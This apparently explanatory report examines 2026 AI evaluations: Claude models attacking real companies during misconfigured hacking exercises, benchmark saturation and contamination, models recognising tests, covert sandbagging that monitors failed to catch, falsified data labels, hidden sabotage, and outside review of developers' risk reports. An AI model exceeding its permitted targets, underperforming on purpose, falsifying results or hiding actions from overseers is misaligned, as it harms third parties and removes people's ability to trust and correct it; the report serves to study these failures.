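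| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after recognising that the target was real |

All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular built. The prompt told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other. Neither company checked every route to the internet before testing or watched the runs closely enough to notice. The prompt also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag, so an agent that failed to reach its fictional target could keep searching and eventually come across real ones.

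Other developers had the same problem with the same supplier, Irregular. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company. According to CTV News, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access. Willison (2026) quotes a report that Google had confirmed a similar case, in which Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during an Irregular test. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the "evaluation supply chain". Biology testing similarly depended on a few specialists at Gryphon, but a shared mistake in those tests would only have distorted the results.

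Faults like these also make the results unreliable. The early version of Opus 4.6 had made its own target unreachable, so its failure to capture the flag was not evidence of weak hacking ability, though the final score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it tried seven more times.

### Reading what the models did

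In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test equipment. It wrote that Claude had attacked real companies because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after a longer analysis, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

The new analysis used experiments as well as the models' written reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers showed each piece of information that Mythos 5 had received during its attack to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model's reasoning clearly reached that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. The model could therefore recognise the evidence but rarely did so during the attack.

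In other experiments, researchers went back to a point in the transcript, changed something and let the model continue many times. This shows whether the change affects behaviour, whatever reasons the model gives. When they strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package, the share of continuations acknowledging that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model kept acting outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations, with or without the stronger signs. Only an unambiguous message that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

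Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about whether access was permitted. It had recognised that the company was real but treated it as a permitted target. In the unmodified transcript, it went on to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was an established business hardly changed this rate (67%). A notice on the system forbidding access cut it to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The practical lesson for test designers is to specify which systems the model may attack.

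Telling the model the permitted targets once at the start may not be enough. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of them immediately before its next step, it stopped 90% of the time. When the model took three steps between the reminder and the decision, it stopped 40% of the time. These runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, so by the end, an opening instruction would be hundreds of steps back.

A model continuing from an edited transcript may carry on with bad behaviour that is already there, so the team also built simulated versions of the incidents that start from the beginning. In the hacking scenario, the only solution lies outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer models.

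Anthropic warns against reading too much into these rates. The software running the scenario is designed to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. The newer models took severe actions only after concluding, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Tests in a safe replica cannot easily show what the same model would do if it reached that conclusion wrongly, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet.

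Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed behaviour this severe. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It now includes such scenarios in its standard testing and sets requirements that outside suppliers must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that other researchers can dispute its reading of the most serious case.

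## Do the published tests still decide anything when a model is released?

OpenAI built MLE-bench and PaperBench partly to find out how close its models were to automating AI research. Its system cards show that in December 2025, shortened versions of both helped the company conclude that a new model had not reached the High threshold, and that by July 2026 it had rebuilt MLE-bench and dropped PaperBench. When OpenAI first rated a model Critical, in September 2026, benchmark results had contributed to the concern, but the most persuasive evidence came from experts who watched the model break into real software.

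### A score from the wrong version

OpenAI reported MLE-bench results in the system card for o1 in December 2024, two months after publishing the benchmark. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that readers noticed o1 often scored lower than its predecessor, o1-preview. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave an explanation that was not in the card: the company had run some of the tests, including MLE-bench, on an earlier checkpoint (a version of the model saved before training ends). He said that the checkpoint was worse at following instructions and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview.

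Roon also said that these tests were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do. But that makes testing a weak checkpoint worse, because instead of just underselling its product, the company may approve a model that would have failed.

The scores may also have been too low for other reasons. METR, which also tested o1, estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, such as mistakes in using the tools provided. OpenAI had rated o1 Low for cybersecurity and autonomy, and Mowshowitz suspected that better elicitation might have changed those ratings. He asked the company which results applied to the released model and got no substantive answer before he published.

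### Tests that could rule a danger out

In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used four tests to assess whether the model matched a strong mid-career research engineer, the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It plotted the scores on charts and described them in the text as rankings.

| Test | What the model had to do | How GPT-5.2-Codex did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's staff | Same as GPT-5.2 Thinking |
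| MLE-bench-30 | Enter 30 of the 75 Kaggle competitions | Worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, better than GPT-5 Thinking |
| PaperBench-10 | Replicate 10 of the 20 papers | Best of OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Explain 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day | About the same as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |

OpenAI chose competitions with less than 50 GB of data and papers that needed less than 10 GB of outside files. This made the tests cheaper to run but left out the most data-heavy work, so the scores are not comparable with results on the full benchmarks.

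From these results, OpenAI concluded that it could rule out High. This is a sensible use of a benchmark, since a low score on small research tasks is more informative than a high one. OpenAI similarly wrote in that card that excelling at all three of its cybersecurity tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. On one of the three, GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8 of 11 simulated attacks at least once in 16 tries. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership reviewed the evidence and decided that the model was too inconsistent to be rated High.

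Tests like these can therefore settle a rating only while models do badly on them.

### SWE-bench Verified

Another of OpenAI's benchmarks had already reached that limit. SWE-bench, which Princeton researchers released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source Python projects by running each project's own tests on the fixes. OpenAI's Preparedness team found that many of the tasks were vague or had tests that rejected correct fixes. It paid 93 software developers to review tasks, kept 500, and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved about 33% of the 500.

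By early 2026 the best models solved about 81%, and in February OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. Its researchers had re-examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had faulty tests that rejected working fixes. They also found that leading models could reproduce details of the original fixes from memory.

Those faults affect at least 82 of the 500 tasks, so a model that had never seen the answers might struggle to score much above 84%. The reviewers in 2024 had missed the faults, which made little difference while models were failing most of the sound tasks too. They became a serious problem once faulty tasks made up a large share of the ones models still failed.

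### The replacements

Two of OpenAI's private tests had similar problems. In the GPT-5.6 card of July 2026, OpenAI wrote that Monorepo-Bench, an internal programming test, was becoming saturated, and that some questions in OpenAI-Proof Q&A were impossible to solve under test conditions. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had used a weak result on OpenAI-Proof Q&A as part of its case for ruling out High. Each impossible question would have lowered the best achievable score by five points, so that result was weaker evidence than it seemed.

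The company wanted more realistic tasks that covered a whole piece of work, and it introduced five tests. PaperBench is not among them, and the company gives no specific reason in the card for leaving it out.

- Internal Research Debugging asks a model to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days.
- KernelGen 1P asks for fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware.
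- NanoGPT asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model.
- PostTrainBench Lite gives it five hours and one GPU to train a basic model to do well on a particular test.
- MLE-Bench Revised has 72 machine-learning problems, some from the original benchmark and some from 2025 and 2026.

The NanoGPT score is the proportion of training time saved:

score = (original time − new time) ÷ original time

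The best human solution scores 72.38%, cutting a 100-minute training run to about 28 minutes. A perfect score would require training a model in zero time, so models cannot saturate this test by reaching 100%. But OpenAI warns that speeding up a small run does not show that a model could design and manage a frontier run.

MLE-Bench Revised replaces medals with a percentile score. OpenAI uses a set-up with much more computing power to produce a range of good solutions to each problem, then ranks an ordinary attempt among them. Agents can also see their score on the test data up to three times. The new scoring should register small improvements better than medals do, but it no longer compares agents with human competitors. OpenAI says this version is more informative than the original, even though it is closer to saturation.

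In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, which matches 32 of 41 bugs. OpenAI called this below its "indicative threshold" for High but did not give the threshold in the text. If we treat the 41 bugs as a random sample of such problems, Astra's true success rate could plausibly be from 63% to 88%. Because that range is so wide, the rating depends on more than this score.

### How Astra became Critical

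OpenAI tracks cybersecurity separately. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The first public warning was OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. The company wrote that, given expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days, it could not rule out that Astra met the definition of Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra did meet the definition. It released the model two days later.

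The benchmark scores had risen sharply. The table combines figures from Astra's system card with those in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 78.5% | 100% |
| OpenAI's newer version (20 flaws disclosed from June to August 2026) | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| Sandbox Bench (22 targets, nearly all with unknown flaws) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
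| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular (real software and hardware) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |

The perfect score was the least useful of these. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists it among the model's achievements, but the system card says that contamination may have inflated it. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different, well-documented flaw and used that instead. OpenAI built the newer version of the test to avoid this problem.

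Some of the fall from 100% to 39% probably comes from the scoring, so it isn't proof of contamination. ExploitBench scores the best of five attempts, while the 39% appears to be an average over attempts, since a count out of 20 flaws would give a multiple of 5%. If Astra had a 39% chance of exploiting each flaw on every attempt, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five tries. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same new flaws is more informative, and it shows a real improvement. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

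None of these benchmarks had a score that meant a Critical rating. In July, OpenAI had listed ExploitBench and ExploitGym as "informational" and had relied more on long attempts to attack real software. GPT-5.6 Sol found promising flaws in those attempts, but it could not turn them into a complete attack, even when people redirected its work. OpenAI treated this as evidence against a Critical rating.

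The equivalent test of Astra had the opposite result. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents, but were not allowed to offer any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the products' names.

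The experts' test matches the definition of Critical much more closely than a benchmark does, but the rating still requires judgement. The definition requires "many" hardened systems, and the test covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a *fully* hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. The results may differ because Irregular's agents had less time or help, or because its targets were harder. OpenAI gave the higher rating anyway, which seems right when a missed danger could do so much harm.

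A model's score can also change while its name stays the same. Irregular reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges, or about 10%, and in September that it had solved 34 of 226, or 15%. The set of challenges had changed, and OpenAI notes that comparison scores may come from later versions of its older models.

The rating slowed one model for a few weeks but left OpenAI's total amount of reinforcement learning almost unchanged. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the August warning, the computing power the company's researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that fall.

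### An automated intern, but below High

On 6 September, three days after rating Astra below High in self-improvement, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had used its own metrics to judge whether it had reached the goal.

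Taken literally, the two statements are compatible. OpenAI's framework defines High as an effect on research equivalent to giving every researcher at the company a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. An intern needs closer supervision than such an engineer, and so did OpenAI's agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still decided what to research and which results to pursue.

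The amount of work the agents did makes the distinction seem smaller. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Some teams that held office hours for researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

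These figures don't establish that each researcher had gained the equivalent of an experienced engineer. A workday of agent time includes failed attempts, and researchers may give agents jobs they would never assign to a person. OpenAI also had more computing power than before, which could explain some of the increase in experiments. The company warns that the easiest numbers to collect, such as the amount of code written, are hard to interpret.

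Still, if the threshold concerns the effect on research, records of how researchers work are more relevant than a test with 41 bugs. A model could fail some of the hardest bugs and still save its users a lot of time. In July, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. OpenAI had rated that model below High too.

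The rating changed in November, when OpenAI gave the newer GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for AI self-improvement and rated the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol below High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). By OpenAI's own account, its models went from the equivalent of an intern to that of a mid-career engineer in about ten weeks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess High separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can at least see which results the company meant to rely on.

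### Models that suspect a test

Even a new and difficult test can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers look for this by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples.

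Apollo saw little misbehaviour from Astra, but because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion about tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded, comparing them to contaminated tests.

Developers can reduce the problem by making the test resemble ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 real tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step in a simulated workspace. A monitoring model flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, so Astra might have behaved better only because it suspected a test more often. But when OpenAI removed every case in which either model voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57%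 fewer flags than Sol.

That check works only if models write down their suspicions, and Astra's written reasoning reveals less than that of earlier models. Apollo raised this problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested much less often than a version of GPT-5.5 did. Sol might have been less suspicious or might have kept its suspicions out of its written reasoning. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's tests, Sol completely misunderstood what the test was measuring, so a suspicious model may change its behaviour in ways unrelated to the danger under study.

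A model may also be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do it. The tests, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put models in the role of a research assistant at an AI company.

Tests can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that the company had already begun to use internally. After the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, OpenAI paused access and turned those failures into new tests.

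### Models that hold back

Capability tests depend on the model trying. A model that deliberately underperforms, or "sandbags", could score below a threshold it is able to cross. The usual remedies for weak elicitation, such as better scaffolds and more attempts, might not help.

OpenAI tested whether it would notice if Astra deliberately underperformed. It instructed the model to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a programming test, the monitor caught none of Astra's deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists this among the most important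 things to know about the launch.

Those experiments measured what Astra could do when told to. They were not evidence that it would hold back without being told to, and Apollo had found that GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy did not drop when the model had an incentive to answer wrongly.

Apollo looked instead at what models tend to do, and OpenAI summarises Apollo's results in Astra's system card. In a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. But it answered some follow-up questions by repeating false claims to a person or withholding corrections.

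The AI Security Institute tested for sabotage of AI safety research, including doing the work worse than necessary in a way that undermines its purpose. It found no confirmed case of either model doing this unprompted, but cautioned that its tests covered only a narrow range of behaviour. It also placed GPT-5.6 Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun. The model continued the sabotage about 1% of the time, according to OpenAI, and in 76% of those cases it mentioned the sabotage in its reasoning but not in its messages to the user.

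Covert underperformance is hard to prove from a model's actions alone, because a poor result may be deliberate or a genuine failure. The model's written reasoning can help show which it was, but Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling what its reasoning reveals.

A model that held back only on safety work could still get a capability rating that is too low. OpenAI's debugging test for self-improvement includes six tasks in which the model has to find misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments in the company's own experiments. If Astra held back on those tasks, its score of 78.05% was too low, though nothing in the card suggests it did.

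## Can outsiders trust research that a developer does on its own models?

AI developers have a financial interest in the results of their own safety tests. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public by late October 2026. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) links OpenAI's management changes in August 2026 to its own coming share sale. A finding that a new model is too dangerous to release could cost either company a great deal, and the people most likely to make that finding work for the company.

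Drug companies also test their own products, but they generally have to register their trials in advance and show the data to a regulator. AI developers have had to improvise substitutes, which vary in strength.

### Choosing what to publish

A developer decides which question to study, how to test it and whether to publish the answer. It also sets the thresholds it judges the results against. Between its two risk reports of 2026, for example, Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

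Selection can mislead readers even when every published result is accurate. Suppose that a share *u* of a company's results are unwelcome to it, and that it publishes all the welcome ones but only a fraction *r* of the unwelcome ones. Then

unwelcome share of published results = (u × r) ÷ (u × r + 1 − u)

If 40% of a company's results were unwelcome and it published a quarter of those and all of the rest, only 14% of its published results would be unwelcome. Readers cannot correct for this because they do not know what share of the unwelcome results the company published. Counting publications does not help much either. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team lists 38 posts, but the list does not show which experiments the team ran and never wrote up.

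PaperBench gives outsiders some reason to trust such research. It went through peer review, and OpenAI published it even though a rival's model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came first in one of the two set-ups. OpenAI has also used outside graders, such as the Gryphon specialists who marked its 2024 biology study, and critics could dispute that study's statistics only because OpenAI had published the footnote they relied on. But peer reviewers and graders see only the work that a company gives them. Coming second on a benchmark was also only a small embarrassment that didn't delay a product or force OpenAI to add safeguards, so publishing it is weak evidence of how the company would treat a result that did.

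Anthropic published worse news about itself in its *Risk Report* (2026), released in August and covering February to July. A blogger's summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that two of the report's four dangers moved up in severity, though neither went above "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous use. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses Anthropic's further admissions that it had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and had once left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also admitted that it had exposed models' written reasoning to grading pressure, which may teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Anthropic would have left these admissions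 out if it cared only about its image.

The same report shows how accurate wording can leave the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one, which METR was allowed to read. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Few readers of the public version would have guessed that the number was so close to 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

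Developers also interpret their own results first. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back. The example comes from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled this better. To its credit, Anthropic's own research had by then undermined the explanation, but the company had already given Congress the more favourable account.

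### Checking work that few people may see

Outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's biology study because the company withheld the tasks as an information hazard. The usual remedy is to show such material in confidence to vetted outsiders, who can then publish their own view of it.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a strong form of outside review that Anthropic tried. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

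On 15 October, two weeks before that work ended, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR staff publish about risk, according to the Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that, before METR had reported anything, staff preparing material for it came across the transcripts that the company's first search for break-ins had missed.

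The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

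OpenAI's secrecy covers weapons questions that might help an attacker, whereas Anthropic said its redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The public may well have an interest in keeping such information from spreading, but so does any company with competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which interest led to a particular redaction. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

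People disagree about how far outsiders should trust this research. In September, Amodei compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, mainly because a bank cannot send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Accountants would normally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

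People also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced that he was going to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic. Such moves bring the two organisations closer, but someone who has worked on a company's safety team also has a better idea of where to look for problems. So few people can do this work that METR would struggle to hire only those with no connection to a developer.

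Even a fully independent auditor would lack agreed standards to audit against, a problem Cotra (2026) sets out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about this that an auditor could verify. Cotra argues that the evidence should therefore be public, because the field cannot develop standards while it relies on private judgement.

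Her argument is strongest where people disagree about method. One competent outsider with access can check whether a company has added up its figures correctly, but many people need to see and argue about what those figures imply about catastrophic risk. A developer can't share the tasks in a weapons test that widely, but it can still publish its statistical analysis, its elicitation methods and the reasons for its cut-off scores.

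Government testers could have more authority over the companies, but they may face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, had begun reporting informally to a White House office. This raised concerns about the centre's independence.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

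METR's reviews let readers compare in-house and independent judgements of the same models. The series began with a pilot in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one from within Anthropic and the other METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low, but not negligible.

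Four more reviews followed in 2026. The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, and the last was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed | Mostly clear evidence, but several supporting claims were weak |
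| May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | Agreed, because of other evidence | Inadequate |
| October 2026 | Risk from misalignment is low | Agreed, as a best guess | "Far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026 | Risk from automated research is low | Agreed | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

The May review shows that outsiders can catch flaws in a developer's evidence and reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing could have affected the answers. It also cited its own earlier research, which had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly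 calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating it completely.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR had run its own tests and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report in response to the criticisms. METR published a review of the planned changes but advised readers to use its original review, which recorded the report as METR had first received it, before those changes.

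The October review is the most important of the four for judging Anthropic's work on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some of the remaining kinds of misalignment.

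METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some of the examples Anthropic had left out of its public report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

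That is a much less comfortable kind of agreement than it first appears. As a rough illustration, suppose that a catastrophe requires three things: the model is able to cause one, it is inclined to, and the safeguards fail. If the chances are 1%, 20% and 50%, and they are independent, the overall risk is

0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.1%

If a later model is certainly able to cause one and the other two chances stay the same, the risk rises to 10%. An argument based on limited ability becomes weaker with each more capable model, and the company's business is to build more capable models.

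Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated METR's wider access. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions. The unflattering result is more credible because a company using its veto to protect its reputation would probably have removed the phrase "far from adequate".

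The agreement in all four reviews could mean that Anthropic's staff are better at judging risk than at justifying their judgments, or that two groups with similar backgrounds share the same assumptions. The reviews don't show which explanation is right. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't either, because even a risk that was too high would usually not have caused one yet.

### A target for the builders

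Another worry is that benchmarks of research skill may help create the danger they measure. Outside groups have used MLE-bench for two years to improve their agents, and developers can train models on tasks like those in PaperBench.

The usual defence of such benchmarks is that an early warning is worth having even if the danger arrives somewhat sooner. Suppose that without a benchmark, a company would notice a danger in month 20, four months before it arrived. If a benchmark brought the danger forward to month 22 but gave a warning in month 12, the company would have ten months to prepare instead of four. That trade is good if somebody uses the extra time.

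A benchmark probably adds little to developers' existing incentives to automate AI research. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include its using huge amounts of computing power internally to speed up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business. A company that takes this view would presumably pursue automated research without Kaggle competitions. Smaller groups may benefit more from a good public benchmark because it saves them the work of building one.

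Developers take the risk of helping rivals seriously, as Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show. But the redacted information was about Anthropic's internal progress. A benchmark mostly reveals a goal, which rivals can often guess, and reveals much less about how to reach it.

It is harder to tell whether the warnings work. METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

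The estimate relied heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. Nobody can choose between these explanations without knowing how each company trains its models, so outsiders still depend on private information even when they use a shared measure.

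Individual tests gave a less useful warning. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had become saturated, and the company had become less sure that the risk was low. METR's November review of the same report found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The models may therefore have crossed it before either the company or its reviewers could tell. This weakens the case for relying on any one benchmark and suggests that developers need to replace their tests sooner.

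### Pressing an unwelcome finding

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in early October 2026, after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He thought the work needed the rigour of a nuclear power station.

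Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's main argument, which is that OpenAI learns by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its guardrails. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face as an example. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

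Robinson's complaint was about culture and haste. In the reported parts of his essay, he does not accuse OpenAI of suppressing a result or falsifying a report, but haste affects what a team can find. Apollo Research said Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence, partly because Apollo had little time for testing. An in-house team working to the same launch date is likely to have similar problems.

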